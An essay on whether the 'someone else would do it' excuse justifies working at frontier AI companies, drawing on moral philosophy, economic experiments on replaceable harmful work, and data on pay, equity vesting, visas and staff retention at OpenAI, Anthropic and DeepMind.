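AI systems now do some of the work that AI researchers used to do, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to help from these systems. This could make human researchers more replaceable or much less replaceable.

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan wrote in 2014 that demand for labour is probably inelastic in knowledge industries, because employers can't easily replace skilled people. AI weakens that assumption. If a company can buy a software agent that does an engineer's job as well as she does, it will hire her only if she costs no more than the agent, and it will take as many engineers as it can get at that price. In the formula, d becomes enormous, so a newcomer adds nearly one whole human job. But she adds hardly any research, because an agent would otherwise have done her work. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan warned that his model counts jobs, when what matters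 is output.

One worker can make more difference when AI systems do part of the work and people must do the rest. Suppose agents can do four-fifths of every project, but a person has to do the remaining tasks, such as choosing the question and checking the result. A researcher who could once finish one project a year can now finish five. Hiring one more researcher then adds five projects a year if a shortage of researchers is what limits the company, but almost none if the limit is a shortage of chips.

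How much difference one worker makes probably depends on the task. Engineers who write routine code are becoming easier to replace, while people who direct or check the work of AI agents may have more influence than any individual researcher had before. The second group includes people who do safety work, since someone has to decide whether a result from an AI system can be trusted. No one knows how long this will last. A company that achieved full recursive self-improvement would no longer need either group, so a worker who hoped to influence it would have to do so before then.

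### The bandits and the beans

If the engineer accepts that she would bring dangerous AI forward by only two hours, she might conclude that this is too little to be wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Glover addresses both this reasoning and the replacement excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch. Each villager has a plate of a hundred baked beans. Each bandit takes one villager's beans and eats them, and the villagers go hungry.

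The next week the bandits are hungry again but have begun to feel guilty, so each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. The villagers again lose every bean, but because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

Glover draws a principle of divisibility from this. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's teaching notes on the paper, explains that when many small acts add up to a harm, each act does its fraction of the harm, even if nobody could detect that fraction. Each bandit in the second raid is responsible for a hundredth of the damage, which is one lunch, as in the first raid. By the same reasoning, an engineer can't dismiss two hours just because no one would notice them.

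The principle applies where contributions add up gradually. Glover treats elections differently, because a single vote either makes a candidate win or has no effect. He also warns against what he calls a size illusion. Someone whose gift to famine relief saves a person's life may conclude that it achieved nothing because it didn't end the famine.

None of this answers the replacement excuse. Suppose a hundred and first bandit waits outside the village, ready to replace anyone who stays home. If one bandit stays home, the substitute takes the beans he would have taken, and the villagers lose just as much food. Glover separates this argument, "if I don't do it, someone else will", from the claim that one's contribution is tiny, and he finds it much harder to dismiss. He accepts that if an act makes no difference to anything, its consequences can't make it wrong.

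But Glover thinks people are too quick to decide that an act makes no difference. Some effects spiral, as when a political party loses a few supporters, others see less point in voting for it, and it loses more. A resignation might work the same way if it makes the next one easier, though it could also leave a staff with fewer doubts. Glover also argues that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less", so a bandit who stays at home may encourage another to do the same, even though his own absence saves no beans.

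### Acts that rarely tip an outcome

Some outcomes change only when enough people act, and only the person who brings the total to that threshold makes a difference. Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that this does not excuse any of them.

Shelly Kagan's main example is buying a chicken from a shop that orders them in crates of 25. Only every twenty-fifth purchase makes the shop order another crate, which causes 25 more birds to suffer. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the shop has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering that order, which comes to one bird on average. In general, if n people act, the total harm is B and the total benefit is g, then each act has an expected harm of B/n and an expected benefit of g/n. So if the group does more harm than good, each member does too, on average.

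A similar calculation works for jobs. Suppose an AI company will start a second research team if at least 50 engineers accept its offers, and the extra team would bring a dangerous capability forward by 30 days. One engineer's acceptance changes the outcome only if exactly 49 others accept, so her expected effect is 30 days times the probability of that.

| What she thinks about the other acceptances | Chance that she is pivotal | Expected speed-up |
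|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 49 is equally likely | 1 in 50 | 0.6 days |
| Any number from 47 to 51 is equally likely | 1 in 5 | 6 days |
| There will almost certainly be about 70 | 1 in 10,000, say | About 4 minutes |

Kagan's averaging fits the first row, where 0.6 days is a fiftieth of the total. The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that real cases often look more like the last row. He imagines a man who prints 20,000 T-shirts every month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. One more customer has almost no chance of changing the print run. Budolfson argues that supply chains contain similar slack, so buying one chicken may raise expected production by far less than one chicken.

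Budolfson is right that a person can't assume her expected effect equals the average. But slack can also raise it, as the second row shows, and someone who knows nothing about where the threshold lies has little reason to think she is far from it. For jobs, the effect depends on whether the company has slack, as it does when seventy good candidates accept offers for fifty posts, but not when the same vacancy has been open since spring. Candidates can sometimes find out by asking, as Todd suggested.

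O'Keeffe-O'Donovan claims that one newcomer has a thousandth of the effect of a thousand newcomers. This is true of the average newcomer, but it can be badly wrong for one who knows that her employer has a long queue of equally good applicants.

Julia Nefsky, another philosopher, objects to how Kagan handles cases where no single act makes a perceptible difference. Kagan considers a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches. Each switch increases the current too little for the victim to feel, but all thousand together cause agony. He argues that at some point flipping one more switch must change how the victim feels, so this is really another case with a trigger. Nefsky replies that this doesn't follow, because the line between mild and severe pain may be vague, like the line between a few grains of sand and a heap, and then no single switch crosses it. If no act can be the trigger,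 each act's chance of being the trigger is zero, and Kagan's calculation gives no reason to refrain.

The arrival date of a dangerous AI system isn't vague in this way, since each engineer's two hours can be added to everyone else's. A company's culture may well be, because no single hire turns a cautious company into a reckless one, but a few hundred can. Nefsky's own solution is that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, as long as the outcome might still fail to happen because too few people act that way. An engineer would therefore have a reason to join others in raising doubts at work, even if her voice alone changes nothing. That reason disappears if competition really does settle the outcome, because then no number of voices would be enough.

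### When replacement is an excuse

Bernard Williams published the best-known case about replaceable work in 1973. In it, George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find a job. An older colleague offers to get him a post at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal. Williams asks whether George should take the job.

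**If only consequences matter**, he probably should take the job. The weapons programme goes more slowly with him in it, and his family has an income. MacAskill reasons the same way about an engineer who joins an oil company to donate her salary. If the next candidate would cause at least as much pollution, her taking the job leaves no one worse off, and the people her donations help are better off. MacAskill thinks the victims of climate change would ask her to take it if they understood the situation.

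On this view, harmful work is excusable when a replacement would do at least as much harm, the displaced candidate won't do similar harm elsewhere, and no better job is available. The scarce AI researcher described above doesn't meet these conditions, because she adds 1.3 researchers' worth of capabilities work and the people she displaces may well go to work for a rival.

The best reply to a consequentialist who thinks he passes is that he has probably missed something. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* lists effects that remain even if someone would have replaced you. The job may change your character, damage your reputation and that of people you work with, and make it more respectable for others to do the same. You are also likely to overestimate the benefits, because people act on high estimates and because you stand to gain from the conclusion. Glover similarly warned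 that if everyone believed harm is fine when it makes no difference, people would persuade themselves that all sorts of harm make no difference. A consequentialist might therefore have to keep the doctrine secret even if he believed it was true, which is an awkward position.

The excuse that someone else would do the work can also be true of everyone at once. If ten qualified people each expect the other nine to accept a job, all ten can correctly say that refusing alone would change nothing. But if they talked to one another and all agreed to refuse, they could keep the work from getting done.

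**If people have rights**, the excuse that someone else would do it anyway justifies less. Todd points out that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot him. The victim has a right against each possible killer, and the presence of another killer doesn't cancel it. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good, maybe you shouldn’t work*, a reply to MacAskill, raises the same worry, that the replaceability argument by itself has no limit and would justify dealing drugs or dropping a nuclear bomb as long as someone else was willing.

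MacAskill rules out jobs like contract killing, partly because he thinks there are strong reasons against them besides their consequences. In a comment on that reply, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposes that replaceability can't excuse an act that violates rights in itself, such as murder, but can excuse one that causes harm only indirectly, through a system that many people take part in. Most AI jobs look like the second kind. An engineer who makes a training run 1 per cent cheaper, for example, contributes only indirectly to any harm that results.

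MacAskill also asks whether the worker changes who gets hurt. A financial trader and her replacement would make different trades and harm different people, so some of her victims would have been fine without her. A risk of human extinction falls on everybody, whoever does the work. If an AI worker's replacement would have added just as much to that risk, nobody would have been safer without the AI worker, who in this respect has a better defence than the trader.

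Many people who believe in rights won't accept the replaceability argument. Katz, writing about consumers who buy goods made by wrongful means, argues that a person can be complicit in a wrong by contributing causally to it, even without making a difference to it. The Uehiro post gives the example of ten hitmen who each give a victim a dose of poison too small to kill. None of them alone causes the death, but they are all still murderers. Politicians often defend arms sales to oppressive governments by saying that the victims would be no better off without the sale. Christensen's *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* argues that this defence will often fail even if that is true.

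For AI, this reply depends on whether building the technology wrongs people. If developers are imposing a serious risk of death on billions of people who never agreed to it, someone who helps them is more like one of the ten poisoners than the ordinary banker. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that the public has accepted it through its governments, will see the job as ordinary employment. Even rights can be overridden when enough is at stake. 80,000 Hours suggests that many philosophers would permit serious harm if the benefits were about a hundred times larger, though their answers range from ten to a thousand. For harm that is only a side effect, the ratio might be two to five. Few people could show that their job at an AI company meets the higher ratio.

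**If integrity matters**, George has a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on what the other chemist would do, because he is responsible for his own projects in a way he isn't for the other man's. Williams thought utilitarianism, the view that we should always produce the most well-being overall, treats a person as a channel for results. It would require George to drop the commitments he has built his life around because of what somebody else would do.

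This doesn't make refusal right in every case, because integrity matters but saving lives can matter more. Williams also describes Jim, a traveller who comes upon twenty captives about to be shot. Their captor offers to let the other nineteen go if Jim shoots one. As MacAskill notes, Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but objected that utilitarians find the answer too easy.

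MacAskill thinks integrity often gives no reason to refuse a job. Some people have no commitment that the job would violate. Others object to an industry only because of the harm it does, so they would be mistaken to refuse a job that would reduce that harm. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it for years to support Karl Marx, which looks more like devotion to his principles than betrayal of them. Oskar Schindler ran factories for the Nazis, but he made sure they performed badly and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

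These examples show that people can keep their integrity in a terrible job, but they don't apply easily to AI companies. Schindler did less harm than a replacement would have because he was free to do the work badly. George would at least have been a reluctant chemist, but his colleague never explained how long a weapons laboratory would keep a chemist who was reluctant. An engineer at a frontier company has a manager who measures her output, and the company hired her because it expected her to be better than the runner-up. Unless her job is to make the models safer, or she can change how the company behaves, doing her job well means doing more of what she objects to.

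## Experiments on replaceability and paid harmful work

Philosophers disagree about what the replacement excuse justifies, but economists have tested how many people act on it. In their experiments, participants can earn money by doing something harmful, and the experimenter controls whether the harm would still happen if they refused. Most participants are students and the sums are small, so we can't use the results to predict what an AI engineer would do for a large salary. But the experiments separate the effect of replaceability from the other differences between jobs.

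### A mouse or ten euros

In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered several hundred people in Germany a choice between money and the life of a healthy young mouse. Some people decided alone whether to take €10 and let the mouse die, or take nothing and let it live. Others entered a market. In the smallest version, one seller and one buyer bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. In a larger version, several sellers and buyers made offers, so if one seller refused to trade, someone else might still do it.

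About 46 per cent of the people who decided alone let the mouse die for €10. In the larger market, about 76 per cent of sellers were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less, and prices fell steeply. According to the abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *Experimentally kill a mouse in/for/because of the market* (2013), the effect was specific to moral choices, since Falk and Szech found only small differences when people traded ordinary goods. They concluded that markets erode moral values.

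The economists Breyer and Weimann (2014) dispute this in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*. They argue that the buyers and sellers were bargaining over how to divide the proceeds of a killing, and that the results "can be (and should be) interpreted in exactly the opposite way". Falling prices are also weak evidence of moral decline, because competition lowers the price of almost anything. A seller who would have taken €3 all along has no reason to say so until a rival offers to sell for €4.

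The most damaging objection is that people who decided alone chose only once, while those in the market had several chances to give in. When Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later let both groups decide repeatedly, the difference between them disappeared.

Markets may still erode morals when they make people replaceable. In the original market each trader could make only one deal, which limited others' ability to replace someone who refused. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman compared this with markets where traders could make several deals, so that a less scrupulous rival could take over the business. In an abstract published by the University of Bologna, they report that morals eroded completely in these markets, mainly because traders believed that others would trade if they didn't. Traders also came to underestimate how moral other people were. Employees who all want to slow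 down could make a similar mistake about their colleagues when they see each other working hard.

### When one refusal saves nothing

*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020) tested replaceability without a market. Participants again chose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. Of these, 124 decided alone and 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Everyone in a group who chose the money received €10, but all eight mice died if even one person chose it, so refusing saved the mice only if the other seven also refused. Group members could not talk to each other or see each other's choices.

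They repeated the test with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. People who decided alone could keep €10 or give the charity €15. In groups of eight, the charity got €120 if all eight members gave up their €10, and nothing otherwise. In some of these groups, members decided one after another and could see the earlier choices.

| What was at stake | How people decided | Participants | Took the money | Harm that resulted |
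|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | Alone | 124 | 46.0% | 46% of mice died |
| Mice | In groups, all at once | 128 | 58.6% | All mice died |
| Donation | Alone | 121 | 39.7% | 39.7% of donations lost |
| Donation | In groups, all at once | 120 | 58.3% | All donations lost |
| Donation | In groups, one after another | 240 | 72.1% | 28 of 30 donations lost |

Replaceability changed the choices of a minority, but under these rules even a small minority could change the outcome. More than 40 per cent of the people who decided simultaneously in groups refused the money, but their refusals made no difference to the mice or the charity.

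Falk and colleagues explain the choices with a rule. Suppose a participant deciding alone would need at least c euros to kill the eight mice. In the group, her refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse, which she thinks has probability p. If only consequences matter to her, refusing is worth p × c euros, so she takes the €10 when p × c is below 10. If c is 40, she refuses when p is above one in four and takes the money when it is lower.

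Each person who takes the money gives the others less reason to refuse, so some of them take it too. About 41 per cent of people in the mouse groups refused, so the chance that seven people chosen at random would all refuse is 0.414 to the seventh power, or about 0.2 per cent. Someone who knew this and cared only about consequences would have to value the mice at more than about €4,800 to refuse.

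Most people overestimated their influence. About half of those in the mouse groups thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that their choice would decide the outcome. Falk and colleagues estimate that if participants had judged the odds correctly, practically everyone who cared only about consequences would have taken the money. When the charity groups played again after learning that their donation was lost, the share who took the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it barely changed among people who decided alone.

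In the mouse groups, 17.9 per cent of those who thought they had no chance of deciding the outcome still refused the money. When people decided in sequence, only 8 of the 153 who knew the donation was already lost refused it.

The people who chose first in a sequence (first movers) behaved much like people who decided alone, and 43.3 per cent took the money. The other 17 first movers refused, and two of their groups saved the donation. In the second round, after most had seen their group fail, 76.7 per cent of first movers took the money. So people will give up money to set an example, but many stop when nobody follows. An employee who resigns in protest may also find that nobody follows.

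In the experiment, any one member of a group could cause all the harm, which makes restraint as fragile as possible. AI development needs many people, and an engineer who declines a job may reduce the field's workforce by only a fraction of a worker. The participants also couldn't make agreements with each other. Colleagues at an AI company can talk, which gives them a way to keep restraint from breaking down.

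### When people agree that the act is wrong

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) asked whether the replacement excuse works for every kind of selfish act. They compared cases where a participant could stop a selfish deal by refusing it with cases where another participant could make the deal instead. They also varied whether participants shared a social norm against the act.

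*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper, reported that when no norm existed, participants were more willing to act selfishly if someone else would otherwise have done so, but that they didn't use this excuse when a norm classified the selfish act as immoral. The published version is more cautious and says only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

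The two sets of results are consistent if the excuse works mainly where people are already unsure whether the act is wrong. In the mouse experiment, killing a healthy animal for €10 sounds like something most people would condemn, but nearly half of those who decided alone did it, so the norm against it can't have been very strong. Keeping €10 instead of giving €15 to charity breaks no clear norm either.

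If that is right, AI workers should find the excuse unusually tempting. Many people consider a career in frontier AI admirable, others consider it reckless, and no profession has a rule against it. A widely shared norm against a particular practice, such as training a model that the company can't monitor, might therefore change behaviour even if every worker remained replaceable. Nobody has tested this in an AI company. A 2024 conference abstract, *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, notes that most existing experiments on the excuse have taken place outside markets.

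### Does work that people think is wrong pay more?

If enough people avoid a job because they think it is wrong, the employer has to pay more to fill it. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, looked for this wage premium in Switzerland. They asked 177 students to rate how moral or immoral 20 industries were, and compared the ratings with 32,638 reports of hourly pay from a national labour survey between 2010 and 2016.

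An industry rated one standard deviation more immoral than another paid 14.8 per cent more per hour, after the researchers adjusted for workers' age, experience, managerial duties and other characteristics. They had chosen some of the industries because they expected people to disapprove of them, so they repeated the comparison with 50 industries picked by assistants who didn't know the hypothesis. The premium was then 7.4 per cent using students' ratings and 9.1 per cent using ratings from a broadly representative sample of 303 people.

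These figures can't show that disapproval causes higher pay. The researchers expected people to condemn banking and credit, among other industries, but banks may pay well for unrelated reasons. Schneider and colleagues used laboratory experiments to avoid this problem.

In the experiment, 240 students competed for jobs in small labour markets over 15 rounds. Each market had six workers, who said what wage they wanted, and six computer-simulated employers. The job was to advise a client who had to choose one of ten options. Nine of the options each earned the client one Swiss franc, about a dollar, and added a child's malaria treatment to a donation to UNICEF. The tenth earned the client nothing and removed one treatment from the donation.

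In the neutral markets, the worker recommended a good option, while in the others the worker had to recommend the bad one and claim in writing that it "will save the highest number of children". The two jobs took the same effort. After every round, the screen showed each worker's photograph and whether that person had taken the job.

Wages in the neutral markets fell towards 2.90 francs, the level theory predicts for people who care only about money. In the markets for dishonest advice, wages averaged 2.58 francs more, and the difference grew over time, even though people who stayed out could see others earning good money. Refusals also reduced the harm in this experiment. Employers filled fewer than four jobs per round on average, instead of the six that theory predicted, so fewer clients got bad advice.

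The economist Robert Frank had already reported signs of such a premium in America in *What price the moral high ground?* (1996), which found higher pay in professions and firms that people considered less socially responsible. Benedict and McClough (2006) followed up his work in *The price of morals*, using 1998 salary data, and found that business economists earned less in sectors that people rated as morally satisfying. Both studies used narrower samples than the Swiss data, and both face the same difficulty in separating the effect of conscience on pay from other influences.

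People could be giving up pay because they love good work or because they dislike bad work. When Schneider and colleagues later included a job that did good, it paid no less than a neutral job. At least in their laboratory, the whole pay gap came from people avoiding the bad work.

### Who takes the job

Before the labour market opened, Schneider and colleagues gave everyone a chance to lie for money in a dice game. Lying could cost another participant money and reduce the donation to UNICEF. About 27 per cent lied for their own gain. In the markets for dishonest advice, these people asked for work 91 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for everyone else, and were 27 percentage points more likely to get a job. In the neutral markets, the two groups behaved alike.

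The pattern also appeared in what participants said about real employers. About a week before the experiment, they had rated how willing they were to work for 26 well-known companies and in 20 industries. Those who later lied in the dice game were more willing to work for companies and in industries that other people considered immoral. These were only stated preferences, but participants gave them before they saw any question about morality.

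People who refused to give dishonest advice could have been trying to reduce the harm or to avoid causing it themselves. A second experiment, with 354 participants in late 2023, separated these motives. Workers in the harmful job had to choose a false statement about gun deaths to show to Americans in a survey. They also moved money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which lobbies against gun regulation. Only 11.6 per cent of participants considered such a transfer ethical.

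Refusing couldn't reduce the number of harmful jobs, because each market had exactly four and "computer workers" filled any left over when too few people applied. But someone who took a job could make it less harmful by giving up 0.2 francs of pay, which reduced the transfer from the standard 0.6 francs to 0.4. The computer workers never did this.

A person who cared only about results had good reason to take the harmful job and make the smaller transfer. This is close to the position of George, the chemist in Williams's example. Yet people who hadn't lied in the dice game were less willing to do so. They applied 79 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who had lied, and asked for an average of 1.98 francs instead of 1.13. One participant refused to take part and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this wouldn't change the donations.

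Their reluctance probably made the outcome slightly worse. In the harmful and beneficial jobs combined, people who hadn't lied paid to improve the result 40 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for those who had. If the same rates held in the harmful job, replacing a worker who hadn't lied with one who had would have increased the average transfer to the NRA by about 9 per cent.

But workers still tried to limit the harm after taking a harmful job. They paid to reduce it 17 percentage points more often than they paid to increase the benefit in the good job. Schneider and colleagues hadn't predicted this difference. Higher pay may explain part of it, since it shrank to 10 points and was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for wages. Workers may also have been trying to make up for taking the harmful job.

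The refusals also cost the employers money. In the last five rounds, the harmful job paid 0.95 francs on average, about 1.6 times as much as the beneficial one. So even completely replaceable people can make harmful work more expensive by avoiding it, and the extra money goes to those willing to do the work.

Falk and colleagues concluded that most of their participants cared about consequences, while Schneider and colleagues found that many people avoid harmful work even when avoiding it does no good. Privacy may explain some of the difference. People in the mouse experiment collected their money in sealed envelopes and nobody learned what they had chosen, whereas everyone in the labour markets could see who had taken the job. Employment at an AI company is usually public too, so reputation is likely to matter there as well. The harmful job in the labour markets also required lying, which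 some people object to whatever its effects.

### From the laboratory to AI companies

The stakes are much higher in AI careers than in these experiments. A frontier company can offer a researcher life-changing pay for work she might believe endangers everyone. Larger rewards should tempt more people, but greater harm should deter more of them, and experiments with mice and a few francs can't show which effect is stronger. The best hint is that some participants wouldn't give dishonest advice even for 50 francs a round, the most they could ask for, but that is very little compared with what a career pays.

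Participants in the experiments also knew what harm they would do: the mouse would die or the charity would lose the money. AI workers disagree about whether their work is harmful, and many think it will do a great deal of good. Someone who thinks AI will cure diseases needs neither an excuse nor extra pay to work on it. High salaries at AI companies are therefore poor evidence that people consider the work immoral, especially because the skills are scarce.

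Workers in the gun experiment could do a little good from inside, but only by choosing between two small transfers. A safety researcher might do far more good, or might find that nobody acts on her warnings. She also doesn't know who would replace her, while participants in the experiment knew exactly what the computer workers would do.

The results on who takes harmful jobs suggest a problem with making work at AI companies less respectable. Some of the people most worried about AI work at these companies because they hope to make it safer, the opposite of what happened in the gun experiment. That may be possible because no strong norm condemns the job. Such a norm could weaken the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, and it could raise the companies' labour costs, but it could also drive away the people most likely to reduce the harm. A norm against particular dangerous projects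 would be less likely to drive them away than a norm against working for the companies at all.

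## Where pay, equity and job openings take AI workers

In laboratory experiments, employers had to pay people more to do harmful work. Frontier AI companies also pay far more than the safety nonprofits, government institutes and universities that would like to hire the same people, though not necessarily for the same reason. Equity and job openings also affect where people work. An employee who wants to quit may have to give up shares worth several years' salary, and someone who wants to do safety work elsewhere may find very few vacancies.

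### What the companies pay

OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). That came on top of salaries, which start above $200,000 for many roles. Google, the next highest among big technology start-ups, paid about a sixth as much stock per employee, adjusted for inflation, before it went public in 2004.

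A few very large pay packages can distort an average. In August 2025, OpenAI gave some of its researchers and engineers one-time bonuses worth several million dollars each, CTech reports. But pay is also very high at OpenAI's British subsidiary, which had only 110 employees in 2025. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026) puts their average earnings at £791,000 in wages and £1.5 million in shares, based on the subsidiary's accounts.

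The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also recruits in London. In 2025 it advertised researcher salaries of about £65,000 to £145,000. The average OpenAI employee in London earned more than five times the top of that range in wages alone, and about sixteen times as much when shares are included.

Nonprofits can pay more than governments. METR, the evaluator with staff inside Anthropic, has advertised technical jobs at more than $250,000 a year, above the starting salary for many jobs at OpenAI. But nonprofits have no shares to give, and shares account for most of the pay gap between them and AI companies. American universities typically pay a new computer science professor somewhat over $100,000 for a nine-month academic year, with a chance of tenure.

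The largest offers went to very few people. In the summer of 2025, when Meta was hiring for its new Superintelligence Labs, Mark Zuckerberg often personally approached researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, got an offer of about $250 million over four years.

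Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. He said it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and that his staff were staying anyway. Their staying isn't clear evidence that they cared more about Anthropic's mission than about money, because they also held Anthropic shares, and anyone who turned Meta down and kept those shares may well have ended up richer as a result.

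### What it costs to leave

Companies usually hand over shares in instalments, a process called vesting. An employee who leaves keeps the shares that have vested and normally loses the rest.

Suppose an engineer joins a frontier company whose shares trade publicly. She gets a salary of $350,000 and a grant of shares worth $1.6 million, which vests in 16 equal quarterly instalments. After eighteen months the share price has doubled, and she has come to doubt that she should be doing the work. She has received six instalments, now worth $1.2 million, and the ten still to vest are worth $2 million.

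She has two outside offers. A safety nonprofit would pay her $250,000 and no shares. A rival frontier company would match her salary and give her a new grant worth $2.4 million, also vesting quarterly over four years. Here is what she would receive over the two and a half years left on her original grant, before tax, if share prices stay the same and nobody gives her further grants:

| | Stays | Joins the rival | Joins the nonprofit |
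|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $875,000 | $875,000 | $625,000 |
| Shares | $2,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $0 |
| Total | $2,875,000 | $2,375,000 | $625,000 |
| Cost of leaving | | $500,000 | $2,250,000 |

Moving to the nonprofit costs her four and a half times as much as moving to the rival. She can therefore leave fairly cheaply if she objects to one company's conduct, but leaving is expensive if she objects to the whole race.

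She can also decide about the $2.25 million one quarter at a time. Staying one more quarter is worth $225,000 more than moving to the nonprofit today, and in three months she will face the same choice. 80,000 Hours calls this problem "golden handcuffs" and says some people stay longer than they think they should because of it.

The shares she already has make it easier to leave, because her $1.2 million would cover the difference between the two salaries for twelve years, ignoring tax. In 2024 Sherwood News asked why OpenAI's employees would stay once they were rich and could easily raise money for a start-up. Equity gives people a financial reason to stay until it vests, and then helps them afford to leave.

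Both effects are extreme at Anthropic. On 30 September 2026, current and former employees held stock options worth $119 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. About $73 billion of that had vested. The other $46 billion should go almost entirely to people who stay, and would come to about $8.7 million each if the company's 5,300 employees shared it equally. The actual split is unequal, and the company's filing doesn't show how much each person holds.

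Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports that Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees hold equity worth more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra put the number at about 2,800 current and former employees, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a lower share price. Both estimates come from models, and Reuters couldn't verify either one.

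### What a stock market listing changes

Employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In April 2026 Anthropic completed a sale worth about $4.66 billion for employees and other shareholders, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). 李 reports in *IPO前再套现* that OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $7 billion of shares in a similar sale.

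Anthropic's listing in November let employees other than the founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, and they can sell up to another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 results. Vesting gives employees a reason to stay, but these limits don't, because they also cover former employees. The listing should make leaving somewhat easier, since employees can now sell at least some of their shares and know what the rest are worth. Whether many will leave may become clearer after the 2026 results.

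Anthropic also plans to make most employees schedule later share sales in advance, which is normally a rule for executives. Many will have to wait 60 days between setting a plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The rule is meant to reduce insider trading, but it also prevents an employee who discovers a serious safety problem from selling her shares before she discloses it. If the disclosure lowers the share price, she loses money along with her colleagues.

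OpenAI's employees are still waiting for the company to go public. Dagens PS reports that Altman says work on AI safety must get further first. Until then, employees who quit keep their vested shares but depend on OpenAI for a chance to sell them. OpenAI used financial pressure until 2024 to stop departing employees from criticising it.

Competition for staff has made it easier for new employees to leave OpenAI. The company dropped a rule that made them wait six months for their first shares, Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee* reports. Someone who soon regrets joining can now leave with some shares.

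Some of this wealth may also pay for jobs elsewhere. Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company will add three dollars for every dollar they give. A safety nonprofit given $1 million of pledged shares would receive $4 million in total, enough to employ sixteen people for a year at $250,000 each. But a nonprofit that depends on Anthropic shares may find it harder to criticise the company.

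### Visas

Quitting on principle is much riskier for an employee on a work visa than for an American colleague, because she can lose her right to stay in the United States as well as money. Someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find a new sponsor, change immigration status or leave the country. Non-residents made up 55 per cent of the people who earned doctorates in AI software and related subjects in the United States in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Many who stay to work need an employer to sponsor them.

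Universities and nonprofit research organisations have one advantage in hiring foreign researchers, because the annual limit on new H-1B visas doesn't apply to them. But a researcher hired on an exempt visa usually has to go through the lottery for a capped one if she later wants to join a company.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped 89 per cent since 2017, according to the AI Index figures in Stark Insider (2026). With fewer arrivals, American employers have a harder time replacing someone who leaves, although those who stay abroad may join a rival in another country.

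### Who changes employer

The venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through public data, found that 80 per cent of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* notes that these people joined between 2021 and early 2023, so the figures predate most of the 2025 bidding.

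SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. Company size explains part of this, as SignalFire acknowledges, because DeepMind had a much larger staff.

Newer data come from Zeki, a British company that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten AI companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

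A high ratio of hires to departures can mean that few people leave or that the company is growing fast. If a company grows by a fraction g in a year and hires r people for each one who leaves, then g/(r − 1) of its starting staff leave that year. Zeki says that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152 per cent a year at Anthropic and 97 per cent at OpenAI. That implies annual departures of about 7 per cent at Anthropic and 21 per cent at OpenAI. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but they suggest that Anthropic does keep people better.

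Most people who leave DeepMind join another frontier AI company. Over the past twelve months, 25 per cent of them went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. At least three in five departures therefore took no one away from frontier AI as a whole, which makes it hard to count resignations as restraint. The engineer's two offers would lead one to expect this pattern.

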